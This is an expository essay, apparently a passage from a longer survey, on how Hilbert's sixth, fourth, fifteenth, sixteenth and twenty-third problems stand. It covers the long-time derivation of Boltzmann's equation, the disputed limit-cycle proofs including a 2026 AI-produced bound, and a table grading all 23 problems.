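Newton's laws do not distinguish past from future. If the velocity of every sphere were reversed, the spheres would retrace their paths. Boltzmann's equation does distinguish past from future, because it implies, as he proved, that the entropy of the gas, −∫f log f dx dv, never decreases. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt pointed out the apparent contradiction. If a gas spread from the left half of a box through the whole of it, and all the velocities were then reversed, the gas would gather in the left half again. Its entropy would fall, which Boltzmann's equation forbids.

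The explanation is that Boltzmann's equation assumes two spheres have independent velocities before they collide, but not after. If one chooses the starting positions and velocities independently at random, two spheres about to meet for the first time usually have separate histories, so their velocities are independent. The collision makes their velocities related, but the equation still holds. In the reversed gas, the pairs that have just collided are about to collide again, with velocities related in exactly the way that undoes the first collision. The assumption fails, so the equation does not apply.

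A proof has to allow for this asymmetry. At the start, independence holds for essentially all arrangements of the spheres. Later it holds only on average and fails for a tiny set of arrangements, including those in which spheres have just collided. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, regard this weakening as inherent in the passage to irreversibility. It also makes the proof hard to extend, because the result for one stretch of time is too weak to serve as the starting assumption for the next.

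### Lanford's theorem

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved the first general result. If the spheres start out independent and very high velocities are rare, then in Grad's limit the distribution of a typical sphere approaches the solution of Boltzmann's equation, and the spheres remain independent. The theorem showed that reversible mechanics and Boltzmann's equation are compatible, but it covers only a small fraction of the average time between two collisions of the same sphere. In air, that average is a billionth of a second or less.

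Lanford wrote the distribution at time t as a sum over collision histories, with no collisions, one collision, two collisions and so on. He then showed that histories with a *recollision*, in which two spheres already linked by earlier collisions meet again, have a vanishing probability, because a sphere would have to hit a target of width ε from a distance far larger than ε. The remaining histories branch like trees and match the terms of a similar series for Boltzmann's equation.

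The time limit arises because the series must converge. The term with m collisions is at most about (Ct)^m for some constant C, so the estimate guarantees convergence only when t is less than 1/C. Similarly, the equation y′ = −y² with y(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 + t), which exists for all later times, but the series 1 − t + t² − t³ + … converges only for t below 1. Lanford's estimates also make no use of the cancellation between gains and losses. Bodineau and colleagues remark, exaggerating somewhat, that this amounts to solving y′ = y², whose solution becomes infinite in finite time.

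The obstacle is also physical. For a short while, collisions link the spheres only into small groups. Simulations and informal calculations suggest that after about one collision time these groups merge into a giant one, much as a random network suddenly becomes connected when it has enough links. The full history of one sphere then involves a large part of the gas.

For almost fifty years mathematicians got past Lanford's time limit only in special cases, such as gas so thin that the spheres soon fly apart for good, or gas very close to equilibrium.

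### How Deng, Hani and Ma control long chains of collisions

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed the time limit. They proved that the spheres follow Boltzmann's equation for as long as it has a smooth solution with few very fast particles, however many times each sphere collides.

The proof divides the time into layers short enough for a series to converge in each. This is enough for Boltzmann's equation, because one can start a new series at the beginning of each layer. The solution 1/(1 + t) can be followed past t = 1 in the same way. Dividing the time is not enough for the spheres, because they are no longer independent by the second layer.

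The proof therefore tracks the dependence. For two spheres, it is the difference between their joint distribution and the product of their separate ones, E₂ = f₂ − f₁f₁. If each sphere is in the left half of the box with probability 50%, both would be there with probability 25% if they were independent. If the actual probability is 26%, the dependence adds one percentage point. Larger groups have similar correction terms, called *cumulants*. The aim is to show that all the cumulants vanish as ε shrinks.

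Kenig explains that the reversibility of Newton's laws rules out an argument that passes only a bound on the size of the cumulants from one layer to the next. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore also carry forward a record of the collision histories that produced the dependence. At the start of each layer, they replace the independent part of the distribution with the solution of Boltzmann's equation and trace only the dependent part into earlier layers. Because that part is small, it can offset the enormous number of possible histories.

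They draw each history as a diagram called a molecule, whose points are collisions and whose lines are spheres travelling between them. Each recollision closes a loop. Allowing one more loop multiplies the number of possible diagrams by at most a power of log(1/ε), but multiplies the probability of each by a positive power of ε. Since powers of ε shrink faster than powers of the logarithm grow, histories with more loops contribute less.

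Most of the proof concerns the claim about probabilities. The probability of a diagram is an integral over the positions, velocities and times of all its collisions, and the loops constrain one another. The proof cuts the diagram into pieces of one or two collisions and integrates over them one at a time. A single collision usually neither improves nor worsens the estimate. A collision followed by a recollision improves it by a small factor, a positive power of ε. A piece with none of its lines fixed in advance makes it worse.

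The order of the cuts matters. For example, cutting a ladder-shaped diagram starting at the end gives one small factor per rung, but another order may give only one such factor for the whole ladder. Much of the paper consists of algorithms that find a good order for any diagram.

For some histories, no order works. Three spheres that stay close together may collide again and again, which closes many loops, but only the first loop is unlikely because the others follow from it. The proof limits how many recollisions a group may have in one layer and shows separately that gases rarely exceed the limit. To show this, it uses a 1998 theorem by Dmitri Burago, Serge Ferleger and Alexey Kononenko, which limits how many times a fixed number of spheres in open space can collide with one another. A longer run of collisions must involve an additional sphere, whose arrival is also unlikely.

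The time layers and this use of cumulants come from Deng and Hani's earlier work on interacting waves, which physicists describe with an equation much like Boltzmann's. Kenig thinks the result on spheres would have been impossible without that work.

### Which fluid equations they reach

Deriving the fluid equations requires a gas that stays in place instead of dispersing. In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem: Derivation of Fluid Equations via Boltzmann's Kinetic Theory*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) put the spheres in a two- or three-dimensional box whose opposite sides are joined, so that a sphere leaving on the right comes back on the left. Two spheres can collide any number of times by going round the box, so the 1998 theorem no longer applies. They replaced that part of the proof with a new cutting algorithm, which relies partly on the fact that two spheres can meet twice in a row only if their relative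 velocity points in one of a few special directions.

This step requires long times. When α is 100, a sphere collides about 300 times in one unit of time, but Lanford's theorem covers only a fraction of the first collision time. The period it covers shrinks toward zero as α grows.

Having derived Boltzmann's equation for long times, they could use the existing proofs of the second limit. In one theorem, the density, average velocity and temperature of the spheres approach a solution of the Euler equations for a compressible perfect gas. The other theorem yields the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid, together with an equation for the flow of heat. It applies to a gas close to equilibrium whose flow is slower than the spheres by a factor of about α, over a time proportional to α. Both theorems hold while the solution of the fluid equations stays smooth. Whether smooth solutions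 of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down is a separate prize problem.

One can first let ε go to zero and then let α grow. If both change together, α must grow very slowly, because the theorem requires α times the duration to be much smaller than the square root of log(log(1/ε)). Taken at face value, α = 10 for one unit of time would need ε smaller than 1 divided by a number with about 10⁴³ digits. For the cubic metre of air, the square root is about 1.8, while α is 4 million. The theorems therefore establish what happens in the limit but give no error estimate for a real gas. Deng, Hani and Ma write that the restriction on α seems hard to improve with their methods.

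### Dilute gases and real fluids

Deng received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at the July 2026 congress in Philadelphia. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) lists the derivation of Boltzmann's equation "for rarefied gases" among his achievements. He devoted his congress lecture to this derivation and its counterpart for waves, according to *Yu Deng, Fields Medalist 2026* (2026), an interview with the French research institute IHES.

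The 2025 paper's abstract describes the result as resolving the sixth problem "as it pertains to the program of deriving the fluid equations" by way of Boltzmann's theory. The abstract of a talk Deng gave in May, *Long time derivation of Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2026), similarly limits the claim to the "original program" for fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute's research award citation, *Yu Deng*, is more cautious, crediting Deng, Hani and Ma with solving part of a problem that otherwise "remains a deep and essentially unsolved problem".

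Pulvirenti and Simonella give the most detailed criticism. They call the 2025 result a landmark because it is the first derivation of the Euler equations from particles in three dimensions. But they point out that these are the equations for a perfect gas, whereas the pressure of a real fluid depends on the forces between its particles. Even with α slowly growing, the gas is barely denser than in Grad's limit, and the spheres hardly ever obstruct each other.

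A dense fluid requires a different scaling, in which Nε³ stays fixed instead of Nε². With ε = 1/1000, a box that is 40% full holds about 760 million spheres, compared with one million in Grad's scaling at α = 1. In simulations, the pressure at that density is about seven times ρT. In 1955 Charles Morrey described a direct route from particles to such fluids, but it depends on a dense system governed by Newton's laws settling into local equilibrium, which nobody has proved. In 1993 Stefano Olla, Srinivasa Varadhan and Horng-Tzer Yau completed the argument for particles with a small amount of random noise in their motion. Without noise, mathematicians have completed it only for special systems, such as rods sliding along a line.

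The main reply to this objection is that the claim never covered dense fluids. Kenig praises the proof as a milestone but limits it to "a rarefied hard sphere gas" and acknowledges that Morrey's programme is more demanding. This answers the charge of overclaiming, but the direct route remains an open problem.

The theorem is also limited to smooth solutions. Compressible flows can develop shocks, such as the sonic boom of an aircraft, where the density jumps, and the theorem stops applying when a shock forms. The box also has no walls, although walls matter a great deal in practice. For example, the Euler equations predict no drag on a body moving steadily through a fluid, partly because they leave out friction at its surface.

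How long the theorem holds now depends only on how long the limiting equations have smooth solutions. A proof that a particular solution of Boltzmann's equation lasts longer would automatically extend the derivation, within the theorem's limits on decay and speed.

Before the proof, some specialists doubted that the derivation would yield the expected equations. Gorban and Karlin warned in 2013 that the answer for compressible flows might be negative, because simplified models gave fluid equations that differ from the usual ones. Their concern applies when the flow changes over distances comparable to the distance a particle travels between collisions. The 2025 theorem keeps the flow fixed while that distance shrinks to zero, so it neither confirms nor refutes their warning. For a gas in which that distance is greater than zero, different equations may still be more accurate.

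Hard spheres are also a crude model, because real molecules attract and repel one another at a distance. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, a November 2026 paper that bears Deng's name, concerns particles with short-range forces. It cites an OpenAI preprint of 23 September on Grad's limit for another class of forces. Forces that weaken with distance but never vanish are more realistic, and Bodineau and colleagues described that case in February 2026 as still fully open. Under such forces, even distant particles constantly deflect each other slightly, so the gains and losses in Boltzmann's equation are each infinite and only their difference makes sense.

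Whether this work completes Hilbert's task in mechanics depends on what he meant by it. Gorban and Karlin think he took Boltzmann's equation for granted as the middle step, which favours counting Deng, Hani and Ma's work as a solution. But in that sentence Hilbert cited Boltzmann's book on the principles of mechanics, and the "continua" he mentioned include water and steel, which Boltzmann's equation does not describe. Pulvirenti and Simonella conclude that he anticipated a whole area of research instead of asking one well-posed question. Grad's exact question about thin gases was answered by a proof 66 or 75 years after he posed it. The corresponding question for liquids is nearly as exact and has been open since at least 1955.

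## Problems 4, 15, 16 and 23: directions of work with no agreed end

Mathematicians could finish part of the sixth problem once Grad had turned that part into an exact question about thin gases. Hilbert's fourth, fifteenth, sixteenth and twenty-third problems are also directions of work. Mathematicians drew exact questions from the first three and answered many of them, but still disagree about whether the answers complete the problems. In the twenty-third, Hilbert asked only for an entire field to be developed further.

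### Problem 4: straight lines as shortest paths

In the fourth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to construct the geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points, and to study them systematically. Euclid's geometry is one. In another, distance is the length of a trip along a grid of city streets, so the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 3 + 4 = 7. A straight line is a shortest path there, but so is any staircase that never doubles back. Hilbert did not make clear whether the straight line has to be the only shortest path, or whether the distance from A to B has to equal the distance from B to A.

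Georg Hamel, who later wrote axioms for mechanics, treated the smooth case in 1903. Suppose that the length of a curve y(x) is the integral of some function f(x, y, p), where p is the slope of the curve. In Euclid's geometry f is √(1 + p²). The calculus of variations supplies an equation that every shortest curve must satisfy. If all straight lines satisfy it, differentiating it with respect to p gives

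∂w/∂x + p ∂w/∂y = 0, where w = ∂²f/∂p².

This means w is constant along any line of slope p, so it assigns a single weight to each line in the plane. The weights can be any positive numbers, and each choice gives essentially one geometry.

Herbert Busemann later defined the distance from A to B directly, as the total weight of the lines that cross the segment AB. A line that enters a triangle through the side AC must leave through AB or BC, so AC cannot be longer than AB and BC together. If B lies on AC, each line that crosses AC crosses only one of the two parts, so their lengths add up exactly to the length of AC. The grid distance comes from giving weight only to horizontal and vertical lines. The segment from (0, 0) to (3, 4) crosses vertical lines over a width of 3 and horizontal lines over a height of 4, so its length is 3 + 4 = 7.

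In 1973 the Soviet geometer Aleksei Pogorelov published what he called a complete solution to the fourth problem. He first made the question exact by asking for every system that satisfies the axioms of ordinary geometry, without those about the congruence of angles but with the added rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. He found that Busemann's construction produces all such systems in the plane, smooth or not. In space, the construction uses planes instead of lines, and some systems may need negative weights.

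The Simons Foundation nevertheless lists the problem as "Too vague". Pogorelov answered a precise version of his own, which leaves out geometries where distance depends on the direction of travel. Even a full classification would not complete a "systematic study", since one can always ask more about the geometries on the list. The label fits Hilbert's request, but a reader who sees only the label would miss Pogorelov's classification, which most mathematicians would call a solution if Hilbert had asked for it.

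### Problem 15: Schubert's counting methods

Hermann Schubert counted geometric figures, often without a proof that satisfied his contemporaries. A typical question is how many lines in space meet four lines chosen at random. Schubert moved the four lines into a special position where the count is easy. Suppose the first two cross at a point P and lie in a plane π, while the other two cross at Q and lie in a plane ρ. A line that meets the first two must pass through P or lie in π, and a line that meets the other two must pass through Q or lie in ρ. One line passes through both P and Q, and one line lies in both planes. The other two combinations are impossible as long as P is not in ρ and Q is not in π. The count is therefore two, and Schubert assumed that it stays the same when the lines move back.

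Hilbert asked for a rigorous foundation for such counts and for the exact limits within which they hold. An example shows why the limits matter. Take the three lines

- x = 0, z = 0
- x = 1, z = y
- x = −1, z = −y.

For every number c, the line y = c, z = cx meets all three lines, and together these lines make up the surface z = xy. If the fourth line is x = y at height z = h, it meets the surface where x² = h. For h = 4 there are two solutions, the lines y = 2, z = 2x and y = −2, z = −2x. For h = 0 the two merge into one, and for h = −4 there are none without complex numbers. If the fourth line lies on the surface, as x = 2, z = 2y does, infinitely many lines meet all four. The answer "two" holds only if one counts complex lines, counts merged lines twice and excludes the infinite case.

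In 1848 a careless count led Jakob Steiner to announce that 7,776 conics (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) touch five conics chosen at random, when the correct number is 3,264. Each of the five conditions is an equation of degree 6, and 6⁵ = 7,776. But a straight line counted twice also satisfies all five equations, and it shouldn't be included as a solution.

B. L. van der Waerden gave Schubert's principle a foundation in 1930, using topology. The lines in space form a four-dimensional space of their own, and each condition on a line picks out a region of it. Moving the fixed point, line or plane moves the region but does not change its class, and one can multiply classes to find how regions intersect. Let s be the class for "meets a fixed line", p for "passes through a fixed point" and e for "lies in a fixed plane". Then s² = p + e, which is Schubert's step of making two lines cross.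 Also p² = 1, e² = 1 and pe = 0, so

s⁴ = (p + e)² = p² + 2pe + e² = 2.

André Weil defined intersections in purely algebraic terms in 1946. He and van der Waerden reduced much of Schubert's method to finding the rules of multiplication for spaces called flag manifolds, whose points are nested figures such as a point on a line in a plane. In 2020 Haibao Duan and Xuezhi Zhao published a single formula for those rules. According to the Simons Foundation, specialists do not agree on whether this work completes the problem.

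One likely reason is that Hilbert asked for both a sound method and the correctness of the numbers Schubert had obtained. Some of those numbers concern figures outside the flag manifolds. For example, Schubert claimed that 5,819,539,783,680 twisted cubics (the simplest curves that do not fit in a plane) touch 12 given quadric surfaces, such as spheres. Steven Kleiman, Stein Arild Strømme and Sebastian Xambó confirmed that number only in 1987. Van der Waerden's 1930 answer may therefore satisfy someone who wants a method but not someone who wants every number checked.

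### Problem 16: the ovals of a curve

The sixteenth problem has two largely unrelated halves, both about closed curves. One concerns a polynomial equation in x and y, whose solutions can form several separate loops, or ovals. In 1876 Axel Harnack proved that a curve of degree n has at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 pieces, which is 11 for degree 6. Hilbert asked how the pieces can lie relative to one another when there are as many as possible.

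Hilbert made one definite claim in Problem 16, that on a curve of degree 6 with 11 ovals, one oval must contain either one or nine of the others. In 1969 Dmitri Gudkov, who had earlier thought he had confirmed this, constructed a curve where one oval contains five. Three years later Vladimir Rokhlin proved a general rule that Gudkov had guessed. It applies to curves of degree 2k with the maximum number of ovals. The number of ovals that lie inside an even number of others (including none), minus the number that lie inside an odd number, must leave the same remainder as k² when divided by 8. For degree 6, that remainder is 1. If one oval contains a others and b lie outside it, then a + b = 10 and the difference is 1 + b − a, so b − a must be a multiple of 8. Therefore a can only be 1, 5 or 9, and all three cases occur.

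Oleg Viro completed the list for degree 7 around 1980. The list for degree 8 is still incomplete, so the Simons Foundation classes the problem as unresolved. But the Weizmann Institute in Israel says that this half led to a new branch of mathematics and that "eventually the algebraic question was answered". Both verdicts are compatible with Hilbert's request for a thorough investigation, because a reader could accept general rules like Rokhlin's as an answer or expect a complete list in every degree.

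### Limit cycles and Dulac's mistake

The other half of the problem concerns motion in the plane. At each point (x, y), two polynomials P and Q of degree at most n specify how fast x and y change. A limit cycle is a closed path that has no other closed paths close to it, so that nearby paths spiral towards it or away from it. The system

x′ = −y + x(1 − x² − y²), y′ = x + y(1 − x² − y²)

has one limit cycle, the circle of radius 1. A point inside that circle moves outwards as it goes round, and a point outside moves inwards.

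Hilbert asked for the greatest number of limit cycles and their positions. The greatest number for degree n is now written H(n), and *Limit-Cycle Replication via Chebyshev Pullbacks and a Quadratic Ceiling for Separable Schemes (2026)* defines it so that it may be infinite. Linear systems have no limit cycles, so H(1) = 0, and *Weakly Normally Hyperbolic Invariant Tori (2026)* notes that this is the only known value. Ivan Petrovskii and Evgenii Landis announced in the 1950s that H(2) = 3. Others had found by 1963 that their proof was wrong, and examples with four limit cycles showed in 1979–80 that 3 was too low.

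Hilbert's request contains three separate questions: whether each system has finitely many limit cycles, whether one finite bound covers all systems of the same degree, and what that bound is. Henri Dulac claimed in 1923 to have proved that each system has finitely many. He used Poincaré's idea of drawing a short segment across the flow, starting at a point x on it and recording the point f(x) where the path next crosses the segment. Closed paths correspond to the solutions of f(x) = x. If f is analytic (given by a power series) and has infinitely many solutions crowded together, then f(x) = x everywhere nearby, so all the paths there are closed and none is a limit cycle.

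The difficult case is a segment that ends on a *polycycle*, a loop made of equilibrium points and the paths that join them. f need not be analytic there. Dulac showed that in the cases that mattered f has an expansion in powers of x and log x, and he inferred that if the expansion is just x, then f(x) = x. This does not follow in general. The function e^(−1/x) sin(1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x, so its expansion is zero, but it crosses zero infinitely often as x approaches 0. If f(x) were x plus this function, there would be infinitely many limit cycles near the polycycle.

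Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in 1981, as *Limit cycles of planar vector fields (2018)* recounts. By then the claim, which was exact and had a published proof, had stood for 58 years. Ilyashenko soon proved it for polycycles whose equilibria are all hyperbolic, the simplest type, and nobody has questioned that result.

### Two long proofs and a new gap

Jean Écalle and Ilyashenko published separate proofs of the full theorem in 1991–92, each hundreds of pages long. Both used finer expansions that also record terms such as e^(−1/x). Such expansions rule out infinitely many limit cycles only if the zero function is the only function whose expansion is zero, and every other expansion has a leading term that determines the function's sign near the polycycle.

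In 2021, five years after publishing a digest of a revised version, Ilyashenko told a conference that his proof had a flaw. Some of his changes of coordinates turn real numbers into complex ones, and his way of returning to real numbers destroys a property that the proof needs. Melvin Yeung set out in 2020 to make the proof more accessible and found a second mistake, in the argument that a leading term exists. His *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* (2024) gives a counterexample to a claim on which that argument depends. The trouble already occurs for a fairly simple type of polycycle. The theorem may still be true, but Ilyashenko's proof does not establish it.

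Nobody has found an error in Écalle's proof, but Yeung writes that mathematicians have not digested it and that it still lacks an accessible, detailed version. He therefore only conjectures that someone can work it out in full without further difficulties. Other specialists have become careful too. For example, Armengol Gasull and Paulo Santana mention the possible gap in *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem (2024)* and point out that their results do not rely on the finiteness theorem. Yeung adds that having two independent proofs had discouraged further work on the question, so partial results received less attention than they deserved. Something similar happened to the algebraic version of the thirteenth problem.

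### The AI proof of a uniform bound

Even if both proofs had been sound, they would not have given one bound for all systems of the same degree, and *Around Hilbert-Arnold Problem* says that neither can be generalized to give one. Dulac's theorem would still hold if three systems of the same degree had 10, 1,000 and a million limit cycles.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 includes a 160-page proof that a finite bound exists for every degree. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) explains the method. Earlier researchers had tried to classify the possible polycycles. The AI's proof instead treats the coefficients of P and Q as additional variables and divides the plane into cells where the motion has a standard form. A closed path crosses the cell boundaries a limited number of times, so only finitely many sequences of crossings are possible. Each sequence gives a system of equations whose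 isolated solutions include the limit cycles. The proof then shows that the number of isolated solutions has a bound that does not depend on the coefficients. This requires a theorem that a function is zero if all its successive expansions vanish, a careful version of what Dulac had taken for granted.

The proof does not assume the theorem of Écalle and Ilyashenko, so if correct it also answers Dulac's question in a new way. No formal proof of the main theorem exists yet. The Lean files cover only a companion result, that systems of the form x′ = y − F(x), y′ = −x have at most two limit cycles when F has degree 5 or less. Xie recommends closely examining 80 pages that check the conditions of the expansion theorem, and the step meant to repair the gap Yeung found.

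The record of the whole release offers only limited guidance here. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, and found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. Most of the release survived its first days, but in this kind of argument Dulac's error went undetected for 58 years and Ilyashenko's for about 30. A Lean version would therefore be more useful here than for almost any other result in the release.

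| Question about limit cycles | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does each system have finitely many? | Écalle's proof of 1992 has no known error but few have worked through it; OpenAI's proof also implies the answer yes |
| Is there one bound for each degree? | OpenAI's proof of October 2026 says yes; no Lean version of it exists |
| What is the bound? | Open even for degree 2, where it is at least 4 |
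| Which positions are possible in each degree? | Open |

The AI's proof gives no way to calculate the bound, so it does not help with the last two questions. Stephen Smale's stricter version of the third, which requires at most n^q limit cycles for some fixed q, is also open. Lundberg (2025) quotes Smale's remark that the limit-cycle problem seemed to be the most elusive of Hilbert's problems apart from the Riemann hypothesis.

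### Problem 23: a field without a question

Hilbert thought that mathematicians had not appreciated recent advances in the calculus of variations, and he used his last entry to promote the subject. He spent much of the entry explaining his own method. To prove that a particular curve minimizes the integral of F(x, y, y′), one finds a second integral that has the same value along every curve with the same endpoints, never exceeds the first integral, and equals it along that particular curve. For example, the length of a curve between two points at the same height is the integral of √(1 + y′²), and the second integral is the integral of 1, which is the horizontal distance. Since √(1 + y′²) is at least 1, and equals 1 only where the slope is zero, the horizontal segment is the shortest curve.

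This is a complete solution to a tiny problem, and mathematicians have solved many larger ones since. In the 1950s Lev Pontryagin and Richard Bellman extended the subject to optimal control, which covers questions such as how to steer a rocket with the least fuel. None of this brought the twenty-third problem closer to an end, because Hilbert had not said what would count as finishing it.

### Whether vagueness helped

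The complaint against these problems is that no one could ever finish them. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, said that solving a Hilbert problem put a mathematician in the "honors class". Pogorelov, Duan and Zhao did work of that kind but have no undisputed place in the class, so a young mathematician who wants one has reason to choose a different problem. Vague wording also lets people interpret the same question differently, as the opposite verdicts on the ovals show.

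Yet exact wording would not have prevented the worst delays. Dulac's question was exact, and so was the twenty-first problem, whose accepted answer was overturned after about 80 years. In both cases, people believed a wrong proof and thought the work was finished. Hilbert also could not have stated all four problems exactly in 1900. Van der Waerden's foundation for Schubert's counts uses parts of topology that did not exist yet, so an exact version written in 1900 would probably have been a different problem. This supports the historian Jeremy Gray's view that the loose entries are "vague for a purpose".

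Gray's defence also implies that the loose entries were fruitful, but the usual evidence for this is weak. *Weakly Normally Hyperbolic Invariant Tori* says that attempts on the sixteenth problem have "unquestionably prompted important progress", and *Growth estimate for the number of crossing limit cycles (2026)* gives it a key role in advancing the theory of planar systems. Both statements come from people who work on limit cycles and naturally think the subject worthwhile. The American Mathematical Society's 1974 symposium on work arising from the problems filled a 600-page book, but the symposium covered the exact problems as well as the vague ones.

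Better evidence would be a method that people developed because of a vague problem and others later used for unrelated purposes. Work on the sixteenth problem has produced some. Viro's technique for gluing simple curves into complicated ones became one of the sources of tropical geometry, which replaces curves with networks of straight segments. Yeung describes active research on transseries, the expansions in Écalle's proof, including a link with o-minimality, a part of logic that studies functions that cannot oscillate forever. But Viro was trying to complete the list for degree 7 and Écalle was trying to prove Dulac's theorem, both exact questions that other people had drawn from Hilbert's loose one.

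One would also have to show that the work would have come later, or not at all, without Hilbert's request. This looks doubtful for the twenty-third problem, since optimal control grew out of engineering and economics. The general theory of topological spaces, which Poincaré had begun in 1895, became one of the major subjects of the twentieth century although Hilbert gave it no entry. Gray attributes part of the list's influence to Hilbert's standing and to Göttingen, then the leading centre of mathematics, so a vague request from a less famous mathematician might have had no effect.

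## All 23 problems graded and dated

Grading and dating all 23 problems by one rule is a fairer way to judge whether vague wording helped or hurt than relying on a few examples, although the sample is still small.

The grades precise, partly precise and vague describe each question as Hilbert wrote it in 1900, even if somebody later found an exact version. Where a problem's title and text differ, the grade follows the text. For example, the title of the ninth problem mentions "the most general law of reciprocity", but the text covers only laws about one kind of remainder.

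Some slips in the problems' wording need a charitable reading. In the English translation, Hilbert asks whether "every integer" is the sum of two primes. The number 11 is not, but everybody understands the question as Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers.

The chance that a question will turn out to be independent does not lower its grade either, because nobody can rule that out in advance. The continuum hypothesis still counts as precise, because mathematicians in 1900 would have recognised a set of intermediate size or a proof that there is none. That grade is doubtful, though, because sets had no agreed axioms yet and some experts deny that the question was ever definite. The tenth problem is only partly precise, because it depended on the undefined word "process".

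In the table, a question mark after a grade means the grade is doubtful, and a dash means there is nothing to date. "In part" means the date applies to one exact question within a larger request.

| Problem | Grade | Stated exactly | Answered | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Continuum hypothesis | Precise? | 1900 (axioms 1922) | 1963 | Independence |
| 1b. Well-ordering of the real numbers | Precise? | 1900 | 1904 | Proof, using the axiom of choice |
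| 2. Consistency of arithmetic | Partly precise | 1931 | 1931 | Disproof on the usual reading, disputed |
| 3. Cutting tetrahedra | Precise | 1900 | 1900 | Proof |
| 4. Straight lines as shortest paths | Vague | 1903 in part | 1903 in part | Proofs for reformulations |
| 5a. Continuous groups | Partly precise | about 1930 | 1952 | Proof |
| 5b. Continuous groups acting on a space | Partly precise | 1940s | Open | – |
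| 5c. Functional equations in general | Vague | – | – | – |
| 6a. Axioms of probability | Vague | 1933 | 1933 | Axioms that became standard |
| 6b. From atoms to fluids, for thin gases | Vague | 1949 or 1958 | 2024–25 | Proof |
| 6c. Axioms for the rest of physics | Vague | – | – | – |
| 7. Powers of algebraic numbers | Precise | 1900 | 1934 | Proof |
| 8a. Riemann hypothesis | Precise | 1900 | 2026 | Proof |
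| 8b. Goldbach's conjecture | Precise | 1900 | Open | – |
| 8c. Twin primes | Precise | 1900 | Open | – |
| 8d. Primes in number fields | Vague | – | – | – |
| 9. Reciprocity laws | Partly precise | 1923 | 1927 | Proof on the narrow reading |
| 10. Diophantine equations | Partly precise | 1936 | 1970 | Disproof |
| 11. Quadratic forms | Vague? | 1924 in part | 1924 in part | Proof for fractions |
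| 12a. Kronecker's theorem, imaginary quadratic fields | Partly precise | 1920 | 1920 | Proof |
| 12b. Kronecker's theorem, all number fields | Vague | – | Open | – |
| 13a. Seventh degree, continuous functions | Partly precise | 1900 | 1957 | Disproof |
| 13b. Seventh degree, algebraic functions | Partly precise | 1975 | Open | – |
| 14. Finite systems of polynomials | Precise | 1900 | 1958 | Disproof |
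| 15. Schubert's counts | Vague | 1930 in part | 1930 in part | Proofs, completeness disputed |
| 16a. Ovals of curves | Vague | 1900 for degree 6 | 1969 for degree 6 | Disproof of Hilbert's claim |
| 16b. Most sheets of a fourth-degree surface | Precise | 1900 | 1972 | Proof that the maximum is 10 |
| 16c. Limit cycles | Vague? | In part | Open | AI proof of a bound, 2026, without a Lean version |
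| 17. Sums of squares | Precise | 1900 | 1927 | Proof |
| 18a. Symmetry groups of space | Precise | 1900 | 1910 | Proof |
| 18b. Space-filling solids | Precise | 1900 | 1928 | Proof by example |
| 18c. Packing spheres | Precise | 1900 | 1998 | Proof |
| 18d. Packing regular tetrahedra | Precise | 1900 | Open | – |
| 19. Smoothness of minimizers | Precise? | 1900 | 1957 | Proof |
| 20. Existence of minimizers | Partly precise | 1930s | about 1957 | Proof, with a wider notion of solution |
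| 21a. Monodromy, regular points | Partly precise | 1900 | 1908 | Proof |
| 21b. Monodromy, Fuchsian points | Partly precise | 1900 | about 1989 | Disproof |
| 22a. Uniformization, two variables | Partly precise | 1907 | 1907 | Proof |
| 22b. Uniformization, more variables | Vague | – | Open | – |
| 23. Calculus of variations | Vague | – | – | – |

Graded by their main requests, eight problems are precise (1, 3, 7, 8, 14, 17, 18 and 19), eight are partly precise (2, 5, 9, 10, 13, 20, 21 and 22) and seven are vague (4, 6, 11, 12, 15, 16 and 23). A stricter reading of Hilbert could change three or four of these grades.

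### The precise problems 14, 17, 18 and 19

In the fourteenth problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that certain systems of polynomials always have a finite set of building blocks. For example, the polynomials in x and y that stay the same when x and y are swapped have two building blocks, x + y and xy, so that x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy. In 1958 Masayoshi Nagata found a system that needs infinitely many. Hilbert had reported in 1900 that Ludwig Maurer had just proved finiteness for a large class of these systems, but Nagata's example belongs to that class, so Maurer's theorem was false.

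The seventeenth problem is about polynomials that are never negative. Hilbert knew that some of them are not sums of squares of polynomials, and Theodore Motzkin published a simple example in 1967, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every such polynomial is a quotient of sums of squares. Hilbert also asked whether the squares ever need numbers that arithmetic on the polynomial's coefficients can't produce. They don't when the coefficients are rational, but they do for √2·x². If √2·x² could be written as a quotient of sums of squares using only rational numbers and √2, replacing √2 with −√2 throughout would give such a quotient for −√2·x², which is negative for every nonzero x.

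The eighteenth problem contains several questions about filling space. In 1910 Ludwig Bieberbach proved that there are only finitely many kinds of repeating symmetry in each dimension. There are 17 for flat patterns and 230 for crystals. In 1928 Karl Reinhardt found a solid whose copies fill space, but never in an arrangement whose symmetries carry each copy to every other. Hilbert had not asked the same question about flat tiles. According to the Simons Foundation's 2020 status report, *Hilbert's Problems*, many people assume he did not realize that such a tile could exist. Heinrich Heesch later found one.

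Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The referees could not fully check its computer calculations, so Hales and his collaborators wrote a formal proof and finished it in 2014. Hilbert also mentioned regular tetrahedra, whose densest packing still appears to be unknown.

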